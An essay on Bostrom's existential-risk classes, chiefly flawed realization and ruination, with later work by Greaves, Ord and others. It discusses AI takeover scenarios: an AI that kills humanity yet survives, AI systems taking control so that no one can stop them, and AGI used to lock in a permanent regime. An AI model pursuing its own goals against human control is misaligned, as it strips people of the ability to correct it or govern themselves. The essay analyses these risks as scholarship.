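# Flawed realization and subsequent ruination in Bostrom's classification of existential risks

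## Bostrom's four classes of existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of existential risk: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization, and subsequent ruination. In the last two, civilization survives and develops nearly all the technology it ever could, but still loses most of its potential. A flawed realization means something was wrong with the way civilization reached that stage, while subsequent ruination means it reached that stage with good prospects and lost them afterwards.

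In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". An existential catastrophe is the outcome that such a risk threatens. Bostrom also places risks on a grid of scope and severity. A car theft affects one person, who can endure it, while a genocide crushes a whole people in one part of the world. Existential risks are in the far corner of the grid, where the harm is crushing and affects all, or almost all, future generations.

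### What "humanity" and "technological maturity" mean

Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" as capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. This definition includes *Homo sapiens*, but it would also include machines with these abilities and descendants who had changed too much to belong to the species. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological category matches what is worth valuing. A transformation that took our descendants outside the species could be very desirable, and permanently ruling out any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

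The definition leaves out consciousness, which matters for one of the cases below. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) notices this gap in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, where she looks for the best definition based on extinction alone and arrives at the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under that wording, this kind of life would be extinct if intelligent machines without conscious experience replaced us. Under Bostrom's wording, humanity would survive, so the failure has to fall under a class other than extinction.

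Technological maturity means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom's examples of such capabilities include self-replicating probes that settle space, far-reaching changes to human biology, and computers that could run emulations of whole brains. A civilization counts as mature if it could develop and deploy these technologies easily and quickly, even if it has not yet done so. A sufficiently powerful civilization of superintelligent machines would therefore count as mature before it had built the probes.

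### Four questions and six cases

Bostrom sets the classes out in a table, but they also work as a sequence of questions:

- **Does humanity reach technological maturity?** If it does, skip the next question.
- **If not, does it survive?** If it dies out first, the outcome is *human extinction*. If it lives on without ever maturing, the outcome is *permanent stagnation*. Civilization might collapse and never recover, level off below maturity, or go through repeated collapses.
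- **If it matures, was the setup good?** If the way humanity matured was "dismally and irremediably flawed", the outcome is a *flawed realization*. "Dismally" means that only a small part of the achievable value can now come about, and "irremediably" that nobody can feasibly put things right.
- **If the setup was good, did the prospects last?** If later developments permanently ruin them, the outcome is *subsequent ruination*. Otherwise there is no existential catastrophe.

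The second question is slightly imprecise, because a stagnant humanity also dies out eventually. Bostrom acknowledges this for repeated collapse, in which the cycles continue for a very long time and then end in extinction without humanity reaching maturity.

A pandemic that kills everyone this century is the simplest case. It counts as human extinction because humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. Another intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years that Earth may stay habitable, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and less likely if the great apes died too. He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if a particular theory of value would judge it fairly benign.

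If a stable world regime permanently halted technological progress, people would survive but humanity would never mature, so this would be permanent stagnation. Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. An equally brutal regime that ruled with mature technology would fall under flawed realization, so repression alone does not determine the class.

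A civilization of unconscious machines could be mature and enormously rich, but there would arguably be nobody to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom treats this as a flawed realization, in which a civilization develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. Greaves adds that the machines' takeover need not be a catastrophe if they went on to create large numbers of beings who lived well.

A good start doomed by rivalry is the easiest case to misclassify. Humanity matures and at first uses its technology well, but its internal fractures are bound to split it into competing factions, which may be impossible to reunite. War between major powers or a wasteful race for cosmic resources then erodes the value achieved. Bostrom classes this as a flawed realization rather than a failure at the last question, even though things went well at first, because the decay follows from the way humanity reached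 maturity.

If humanity reaches maturity with sound prospects and a hostile alien civilization destroys it a million years later, the loss counts as subsequent ruination, even if everyone dies, because nothing in the initial setup made it inevitable. The class "human extinction" covers only extinction before maturity, so it would include aliens killing everyone next year.

Heat death, the state in which the universe has no usable energy left, ends even the best-run civilization. Bostrom does not count it as subsequent ruination if humanity has by then realized a reasonably large part of its potential, and he calls such futures "existential successes". The word "premature" in his definition of existential risk excludes these cases. Every civilization ends at some point, so a definition that treated every ending as a catastrophe would not help people decide what to do.

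### Why survival is not enough

The argument for looking beyond extinction starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument about how bad extinction is. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. Parfit believes most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

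Parfit considers the step from 99 to 100 percent of people killed worse than the step from peace to 99 percent, because the final 1 percent of deaths also ends civilization's future. He holds this even though the first step kills ninety-nine times as many people. Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If the whole possible history of civilization were a day, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second.

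Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the future lives at stake is about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. He assumes a billion people living sustainably on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, with no space settlement and no minds running on computers. With both, his lower bound is 10⁵² lives of normal length.

If the lost future accounts for most of the harm in an existential catastrophe, it matters less whether anyone survives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a surviving civilization realizes 1 percent of the value that was open to it. This outcome is nearly as bad as extinction, which would have lost all of that value, and both are far worse than a good future. The same reasoning applies to Parfit's middle case, a war that kills 99 percent of people. Such a war is much less bad than total extinction only if the survivors eventually rebuild, because otherwise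 most of the future is lost anyway.

All this depends on giving weight to lives that would otherwise never begin. For simplicity, Bostrom assumes that value adds up across lives, and that it does not matter when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Many philosophers reject some part of this. But the wider classes do not depend on Parfit being right about extinction. Greaves points out that people who do not find extinction enormously bad are still likely to consider a permanent totalitarian takeover, in which most future people exist and live badly, a catastrophe.

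Bostrom complained in 2013 that most discussion had dealt with extinction alone, and some still does. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) reviews the possible causes of extinction. It uses Bostrom's definition of existential risk but deliberately restricts the term to scenarios that bear on extinction, and describes some of the remainder as "more esoteric dystopian scenarios". This restriction is sensible for a review of extinction, but it means that "existential risk" has a much narrower meaning in some of the literature than in Bostrom's paper.

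Because the possible loss is so large, Bostrom also proposes a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point saves 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as saving a million people for certain. Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, not as a principle of absolute validity, since there are other moral ends. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Maximin, he writes, would have us "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", because some risk of extinction will always remain and the rule would have us plan as if extinction were imminent.

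Maxipok is harder to follow than a rule against extinction because an OK outcome has to avoid all four classes of existential risk. For example, global surveillance strong enough to stop anyone from using a civilization-ending weapon might prevent extinction, but Bostrom warns that without adequate safeguards it would also create a very significant risk of permanent stagnation or flawed realization under a totalitarian regime.

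### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The 2013 classification replaced an earlier one from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which had four categories with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends. These categories rely on the idea of "posthumanity", a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of the two texts, based on their definitions and examples.

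| Category in 2002 | What happens | Closest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives but realizes a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable | Flawed realization, where mature technology never goes to good use |
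| Whimper, through evolution | Competition gradually erodes what we value | Flawed realization, where a good start is bound to decay |
| Whimper, through aliens | A hostile civilization conquers or destroys ours | Subsequent ruination |

The later scheme splits up the whimpers. In the evolutionary whimper, agents that spend resources on anything unproductive, including most of what we care about, lose ground to agents that do not. Bostrom thought that the only way to avoid this might be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, and that near-term choices might make the bad outcome inevitable. This whimper seems clearly to match the 2013 account of a good start that must decay, which has the same structure and reuses one of the examples, a colonization race that burns up cosmic resources.

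Bostrom classed alien conquest as a whimper for a different reason. By the time we met the aliens, our civilization would probably be so large that destroying it would take a long time, and he counted a slow end as a whimper. The later definitions no longer use speed. They depend on whether humanity had matured and whether the setup already contained the cause of the loss. This also affects the first row of the table, since a sudden disaster that wiped out a mature civilization with good prospects would have been a bang in 2002 but is subsequent ruination in 2013.

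The later division of the whimpers was already visible in 2002. Bostrom wrote then that the evolutionary whimper should weigh heavily in long-term strategy, but that we could safely leave the aliens to future generations because we can do nothing about them now.

### Ord's three outcomes

The philosopher Toby Ord later proposed a simpler division in *The Precipice* (2020), which sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of state that becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilization is intact but has little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Ord follows Bostrom in using "humanity" broadly, and says in the second chapter that any moral agents we create in future would count.

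Technological maturity plays no part in this division, so it does not preserve the boundaries of Bostrom's last two classes. Cases of flawed realization mostly fall under dystopia. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* says that Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", one that its inhabitants want, include worlds where we deliberately replace ourselves with machines incapable of feeling. That is close to Bostrom's civilization of unconscious machines. Dystopia also includes some of what Bostrom calls stagnation, because Ord counts a future that merely locks in the present state of civilization, for instance by giving up further technological progress for good, as an existential catastrophe.

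The case of a good start doomed by rivalry is harder to classify. It may fit Ord's "undesired dystopia", which the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes as a world that nobody wants but that persists because individual and collective interests diverge. But if the rivals eventually destroyed each other, the result would be extinction.

Ord's division has no separate category for subsequent ruination. An alien conquest that killed everyone would count as extinction, whether it happened before maturity or long after, and one that left people alive in permanent subjection would count as a dystopia.

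## Flawed realization and the ways it could come about

Bostrom divides flawed realization into two kinds. In an unconsummated realization, a civilization develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. In an ephemeral realization, it starts well but is bound to decay. Most of the AI takeovers that people worry about would be unconsummated realizations. The main argument that an ephemeral realization could happen is about competition and does not require any AI to malfunction.

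### Mature technology that never does much good

Bostrom's least controversial example of an unconsummated realization is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused. He expects general agreement that this would be an existential catastrophe if nobody reversed it. In his less obvious examples, a future might contain much less consciousness than its resources could have supported, or vast numbers of minds that are far less happy than they could have been. It might also be full of very happy minds but lack some other crucial ingredient. An unconsummated realization therefore need not seem bad to the people living in it.

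In the best-known example, unconscious machines replace people. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Some people become "uploads", computer emulations of their scanned brains, and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate mental abilities such as arithmetic or language and sell them as standard modules. An upload that uses the best arithmetic module does better than one that does its own arithmetic. Eventually the most competitive uploads outsource even the decisions about their own lives, and what remains may be extremely capable but contain no conscious beings.

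Bostrom compares the result to corporations and states, which we usually assume have no consciousness beyond that of the people in them. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon processors. He admits that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly a human mind if the modules have to fit each other closely, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of that.

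This would be hard to detect. As of late 2026 there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, and the main theories disagree about what to look for. Global workspace theory links consciousness to how a system shares information internally, so the right software might be enough. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, so an ordinary computer could run a perfect emulation of a brain and have almost no experience. A civilization of uploads running on such computers could therefore have almost no conscious experience, even if nobody had outsourced anything.

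A single person could also take control of the future. In 2002 Bostrom considered a case in which mind uploading arrived before human-level AI. One upload might become smart enough to improve itself, and use each gain in intelligence to make further ones, while everyone else stayed at a roughly human level. It could then stop anyone else from uploading, and the world would reflect one egoist's preferences, which in the worst case would be "worse than worthless". A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could do much the same by choosing the AI's goals. The AI might work exactly as its owners intended, so learning how to make AI obedient would not remove this risk, and might make such a takeover easier.

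In Bostrom's last route, humanity chooses badly without anyone meaning harm. He points out that even if a completely reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, and everyone agreed on one, they could still choose a future that is dismally flawed but looks like the best one available. A possible example comes from one of his footnotes. If helping suffering wild animals is an important value, a mature civilization that never did so could count as a flawed realization, however content its citizens were.

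Bostrom's response to this kind of uncertainty is to keep options open. He wants humanity to become wiser, more capable and better at coordinating without corrupting its values, and to avoid irrevocable mistakes in the meantime. This is sensible, but it requires people to recognize which choices are irrevocable, and the genie's offer would be tempting because the choice would look so good.

### Where AI takeover falls

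In his 2002 paper, Bostrom puts badly programmed superintelligence in two categories. He lists it among the extinction scenarios, with the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He also lists a superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals among the cases where an advanced civilization arises but realizes very little of what is desirable.

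The 2013 definitions give a single, if surprising, answer for most of these cases. "Humanity" includes machine intelligence, so if an AI kills every human being but survives, humanity is not extinct. If the AI then reaches technological maturity but wastes nearly all the possible value, the outcome is a flawed realization. Applying the definitions to other takeovers gives the following results.

| What happens after an AI takes over | Class |
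|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and the AI breaks down before reaching maturity | Human extinction |
| The AI survives but never reaches maturity, or keeps civilization below it for good | Permanent stagnation |
| The AI reaches maturity and pursues goals of little value, whether or not people survive | Flawed realization |
| The AI reaches maturity and creates a very good future | No existential catastrophe |
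| People regain control and repair the damage | No existential catastrophe |

The first row also covers an AI that could kill everyone but could not develop science and technology by itself, because it would not count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Because maturity requires only the ability to develop the remaining technologies quickly, a flawed realization could begin soon after the first superintelligence, long before anyone had settled another star.

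Some researchers think that this could happen very soon. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He told the audience that there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A week later he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, and these are his personal judgments rather than the output of a model.

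They are not estimates of the probability of flawed realization either. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and nobody could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and he thinks human self-determination would end even if they didn't. That outcome fits several rows of the table. A takeover would lead to a flawed realization only if the AI reached maturity, nobody could undo what it had done, and it did little of value with the future.

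### Could a future run by AI still be good?

The most disputed of these claims is that an AI would do little of value. Greaves argues that a takeover by unconscious machines need not be a catastrophe if they create many beings who live well, and the same argument applies to any AI that takes over.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano considered when an AI that does not share our goals would still be a good successor. He imagined building an AI by simulating Earth until evolution produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, then showing its inhabitants the real world and handing it over to them. They would have their own aims rather than ours, but it is hard to call a future run by such people worthless. We could first check whether they would be similarly generous to a civilization they had simulated.

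This is a very special kind of AI, and Christiano was less optimistic about AI in general. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the other side, quotes his remark that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano disagreed. He thought this feeling came from comparing AIs to our children, when comparing them to our corporations would be just as accurate. He also doubted that an AI with other goals would produce much valuable experience by accident, since nobody would be trying to produce it.

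*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* traces much of the pessimism about such AIs to the stereotype of the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It bases this claim partly on a Twitter poll by the essay's author, which is weak evidence of why people are pessimistic and no evidence of what a real AI would want. But the underlying point seems right, because unaligned AIs could have a huge range of goals, and some of them would lead to much better futures than paperclips.

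In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a society of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit as "a Disneyland with no children". The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) that even a mindless economy might eventually generate self-copying patterns, which could evolve into new conscious creatures. Alexander described much of the post as "total crackpottery", and it would be unwise to rely on it. But if the idea were right, such a society might not be "irremediably" flawed, as Bostrom's definition requires.

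If an AI killed all eight billion people alive and then built a splendid civilization of happy machines, this would not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definitions. That result is uncomfortable, but the concept covers only the long-term potential of intelligent life, and people have many other reasons to object to being killed.

### A good start that cannot last

In an appendix to the 2002 paper, Bostrom argues in eleven steps that ephemeral realization is possible. He describes them as "a suggestive narrative" rather than a proof.

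Bostrom argues that evolution cannot be trusted to improve things. Evolution did lead from simple replicators to human beings, but this is weak evidence about what usually happens, because anyone able to look back on evolution must live on a planet where it produced observers. The slow pace of human evolution at present is not reassuring either. It is slow because a human generation takes at least fifteen years or so, whereas uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly. They could also redesign themselves in advance rather than wait for competitors to displace them.

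In the 2004 paper Bostrom adds that an upload population might double within days. No economy could grow that fast for long, because unchecked copying is exponential, while even a civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially. Without limits on reproduction, average income would fall towards subsistence, and few could afford activities that did not pay.

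The things we value may be among those activities. In the 2004 paper, Bostrom's list of what gives life meaning includes humour, love, art, friendship and parenting. Our ancestors evolved a taste for play because it was useful to them. Play might not be useful to an upload, whose most competitive way of life could be endless repetitive work. Agents who spend some of their resources on unproductive pursuits, whom Bostrom calls "hobbyists", would then lose ground to agents who only worked.

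Hobbyists could lose ground in two ways. Their share of all resources might keep shrinking while they kept what they had, or their holdings might shrink until they died out. The first can happen without the second, as an invented example shows. Suppose that hobbyists and pure workers start with equal wealth, and that the hobbyists' wealth grows by 0.1% a year and the workers' by 0.2%. After *t* years, the hobbyists' share of the total is about 1 / (1 + e^(0.001*t*)), which is 27% after 1,000 years and under 1% after 5,000. But by then the hobbyists own almost 150 times as much as they started with.

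If property rights are secure everywhere, the hobbyists' decline may be only relative. Bostrom says that this might or might not amount to an existential catastrophe, depending on how much potential was lost. The hobbyists' smaller share isn't enough to decide whether it does because, as he notes in the later paper, mindless but productive agents could still leave them with more in total. The loss is what the hobbyists could otherwise have had, including unowned resources that the workers reached first. Without secure property rights, hobbyists risk losing everything, and enforcing such rights over cosmic distances seems hard.

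Bostrom gives three reasons why a market might not protect hobbyists, even though people who value art or friendship will pay for it. Powerful competitors might rob the hobbyists, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Hobbyists' values might also drift over long periods, or fail to pass to their descendants. And if a million people all want hobbyists to exist in the far future, each may leave it to the others to pay.

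Bostrom also considers whether apparently useless behaviour might survive because it is a signal. A peacock's tail is a burden, which makes it good evidence that the peacock is fit. Perhaps future minds will write poetry for the same reason. But much display in nature is tied to sexual selection, and uploads may not reproduce sexually. They might also prove their abilities with less effort by having an auditor inspect them directly. Some signals of this kind, such as gang violence, aren't worth having either.

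Society could try to prevent this decay by changing which ways of life succeed, for example by taxing pure workers and subsidizing hobbyists. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't, and the same competition would start again between countries. So Bostrom concludes that, if decay is the default path, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement.

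The conclusion depends heavily on whether the future will reward these traits, and Bostrom says we have no strong reason to think it will or that it won't. He also describes a way that hobbyists might survive a war for resources. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some hobbyists might bargain their way onto the winning side and be safe from then on. He thinks this route is risky and has significant drawbacks, and the winning alliance would in effect be a singleton anyway. He acknowledges that deliberately creating a singleton is also dangerous, because an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

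The same competition could lead to either kind of flawed realization. The realization would be unconsummated if outsourcing eliminated consciousness before the civilization had done anything good with mature technology. It would be ephemeral if a golden age came first but was bound to end this way.

### The race for space

Competition might be most wasteful at the edge of an expanding civilization. The economist Robin Hanson analysed this in a 1998 paper on what he called "burning the cosmic commons". Colonists who put all their resources into launching more probes will tend to reach new territory ahead of those who stop to build something worthwhile. After many rounds, the lineages at the frontier do little except spread, and they may use up the resources they pass through. Bostrom warned that such a race might be difficult or impossible to stop once it began.

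The researcher Carl Shulman has replied that valuing other things may put an expanding civilization at very little disadvantage. A civilization that ultimately wants happy lives has just as much reason to claim resources early as one that only wants to spread, because it can expand first and enjoy the results later. Some of what Bostrom wrote in 2013 supports this reply. A civilization would take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could ever obtain, so what happens just after maturity matters little, and even a delay of several million years would be "brief". Some computations might also become more efficient as the universe cools, which is another reason to wait.

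In the example above, Shulman's reply means that the gap in growth rates could be tiny. If it were a thousandth as large, the hobbyists would still have 49.9% of the total after 5,000 years. But they would fall below 1% after about five million years if growth somehow continued that long, so a small handicap is safe only if the race ends before the losses become large. Shulman's reply also requires the patient colonists to keep their values through the whole race and their rivals to leave something worth inheriting. It makes Hanson's outcome look much less inevitable but doesn't rule it out.

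### Gradual disempowerment

Competition raises a similar worry about much nearer technology. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society through incremental AI development, without a sudden breakthrough or openly hostile AI. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, organizations that rely on it outcompete those that don't, and have less and less reason to care what people want.

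*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this, in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. No single AI or event is responsible, so it is hard to say when someone should have stepped in.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count losing influence in this way as an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent and there is no realistic way back. Delegating a great deal to AI is not enough, because people might keep the right to overrule it and the ability to replace it.

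For the outcome to be a flawed realization, civilization also has to reach technological maturity. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power, which is not guaranteed. If the disruption permanently halted technological development, the result would be stagnation instead. If an economy run by AI reached maturity but served ends of little value, the realization would be unconsummated. It would be ephemeral if people at first lived very well on mature technology but had lost the means to correct the system by the time it began to drift.

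To count as a flawed realization, the future also has to be a poor one. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent human disempowerment as an existential outcome even if people survive and prosper materially. Bostrom's definition depends on how much of the possible value is lost, so if AI-run institutions reliably gave people and other minds excellent lives, he could count the result as a success. Someone who thinks self-government is a crucial part of a good future would disagree and call it an unconsummated realization.

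## How bad and how permanent a flaw must be

A flawed realization has to be both dismal and irremediable, but Bostrom does not say how small a part of the achievable value a dismal future realizes, or how slim the chance of repair has to be. People who set these thresholds differently will disagree about which futures to prevent.

### How much value has to be lost

Bostrom judges a future by all the value it ever produces, not by its condition just after technological maturity. As an invented example, suppose two civilizations each last a billion years with constant resources. The first wastes 99% of its resources for a million years and then uses everything well. The second uses everything well for a million years and then wastes 99%. The first realizes 99.9% of the possible value and the second about 1.1%, so only the second could be dismal, even though it looks far better for the first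 million years.

Bostrom thinks the long run matters even to people who care only about individuals who already exist. Mature technology might let those individuals live indefinitely, and how much life they could have would then depend on the resources they controlled.

Bostrom acknowledges that adding up value requires a view about what is valuable. He defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, but flawed realization and subsequent ruination in terms of value. He compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. A jar of sterile pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but in harder cases the answer may depend on a value judgement.

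In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that only a small group holds the values in question. They trace the standard definitions to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines total utilitarianism (we should maximize the sum of wellbeing), transhumanism (exploring ways of life beyond the human has value) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future should often decide what we do now). In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

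Their most telling example is a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme puts this in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone, which many people would find strange. The example is a case of permanent stagnation, one of the classes that Bostrom considers descriptive. Even if "never reaches technological maturity" is a neutral description, calling that outcome a catastrophe is a value judgment, so his values affect these classes too.

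Bostrom argues that very different moral views agree about the clear cases. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the future of humanity as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty, and an existential catastrophe would end or cripple that project. We might also owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. For unclear cases, Bostrom adds that we have a reason to avoid an outcome if we are sure it would not be good, even if we are unsure whether it would be bad. This is right, but it does not settle the most contested futures, such as a world run by AI or a radical change in human nature, which are contested because they might be very good.

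Cremer and Kemp accept that there are futures almost nobody would want, and they suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value reject. They would also separate the study of what might cause extinction from the ethics of which societies are worth having. That separation suits estimates of the risk from asteroids, but it is less helpful for flawed realization, because identifying one requires first deciding what makes a future good.

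Greaves makes the size of the loss more precise. She leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys more than a fraction α of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. She sets the value of immediate, painless extinction at zero. She suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, since the concept is vague.

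The table applies both thresholds to three futures, on the assumption that people could previously expect to achieve everything that was possible.

| Value of the future, as a share of what was possible | Share lost | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 30% | 70% | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 60% | 40% | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The assumption matters because Bostrom compares a future with what could have been, while Greaves compares it with what people could expect. Suppose they could expect only 40% of what was possible. The 5% future then loses 87.5% of the expected value, too little to meet the α = 0.9 threshold. The 30% future loses a quarter and meets neither threshold, and the 60% future is an improvement. Someone who is pessimistic about the future will therefore count fewer events as catastrophes under Greaves's definition.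 Under Bostrom's, a future that realizes 5% of what was possible is dismal regardless of what anyone expected.

### Outcomes worse than nothing

Some futures might be worse than extinction, and these fit badly on a scale that runs from nothing to everything achievable. In a footnote, Bostrom says one could add a level of "hellish severity" to his grid of risks, for states much worse than death, but he does not explore the idea.

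Greaves's formula can partly handle futures with negative value. If a future is worth minus half of the expected value, the loss is 150%, which exceeds any threshold. But the formula then puts a world of endless torture in the same category as an empty one. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, has the same limitation. If someone replaced a 1% risk of extinction with a 1% risk of permanent hell, the probability of an "OK outcome" would not change, although the second risk is clearly worse. Bostrom does recognize that one existential catastrophe can be worse than another, since he points out that a catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

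Greaves also describes a case of enormous but brief suffering, in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century who all live in torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could match that of extinction. She suggests that we might still want to exclude this case by requiring the loss to be permanent, because the scenarios people actually worry about lower the value of the whole future. That requirement would make the concept more focused, but it would also exclude some events that are as bad as extinction.

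### When a flaw is permanent

Greaves shows that it is too strict to call a loss permanent only when the good futures are no longer possible. If a totalitarian regime took over the world and would probably last until humanity died out, but had about a 1% chance of being overthrown, the best future would still be possible. So if humanity's "potential" means the best future still open to it, nothing would have been lost. Hardly anything would ever count as a loss under that definition, because even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring humanity back.

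Defining potential as what humanity would achieve if it acted as well as possible from now on doesn't help either. A dictatorship is a catastrophe largely because we don't expect people to act that way under it. Greaves concludes that "potential" only works if it means expected value. If the world under the regime is worth nothing and overthrowing the regime would restore all the lost value, the takeover destroys 99% of the expected value, so it is a catastrophe at either threshold. If the rebels then succeeded against the odds, she would call their victory an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

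This account combines severity and permanence into a single number. Under the same assumptions, a regime with a 40% chance of being overthrown destroys 60% of the expected value, which is a catastrophe at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9. Bostrom treats severity and permanence as separate requirements. A 1% chance of escape probably meets his permanence requirement, since "irremediably" means only that nobody can feasibly put things right, but it is much less clear whether a 40% chance would.

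A flaw can also be permanent even if almost no one knows it. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship uses powerful AI to make itself impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. If they later discover the truth, their expectations collapse, but the catastrophe seems to have happened when the regime took over, not when they made the discovery.

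A definition of catastrophe based on how new information changes expectations would wrongly count learning that the regime is permanent as a catastrophe. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth 100 if it isn't and nothing if it is. They expect a value of 90, which falls to zero once they learn that the regime is permanent. Greaves prefers to ask what the discovery would cause. Finding out that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so by this test the discovery does no damage and the expected value stays at 90.

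### How AI could make an outcome last

Past regimes are weak evidence about how long a future one could last. They fell because foreign powers invaded, their leaders died, new technologies changed society, or their own soldiers and subjects turned against them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove all of these causes. A society could then enter lock-in, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Ending old age alone would probably not be enough to cause lock-in. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would have held power for only four more years.

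*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant world power could use AGI to make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal. It would then give this AGI control of the police and armed forces, by then largely made up of machines, and store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. As the working AIs learned and changed, the power would regularly reload the original and check their decisions against it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

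Digital copies make the storage part easy. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. The citizens might not object either, because a regime that could design new minds could design them to approve of it. It would then have no need to spy on them.

Keeping an AI's values fixed while it keeps learning is harder. In humans, values seem to be mixed up with habits and ways of thinking, and new experiences can shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, if the same is true of AIs, an institution could restart fresh copies for important decisions, let many AIs vote, or keep its AIs away from arguments that might change their minds. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

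All of this depends on giving an AI the intended goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. Failing to do so would not necessarily keep the future open, because AIs with the wrong goals might take over. Even a successful institution could fall to a more powerful alien civilization, and it would eventually run out of usable energy. Aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They say this is feasible, not that it will happen, since people might not want such an institution or might be unable to agree on one.

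A government could make its control permanent in stages. If it secured its power for ten years, it could use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because of it, the decisive moment could come well before the technology for permanent control exists.

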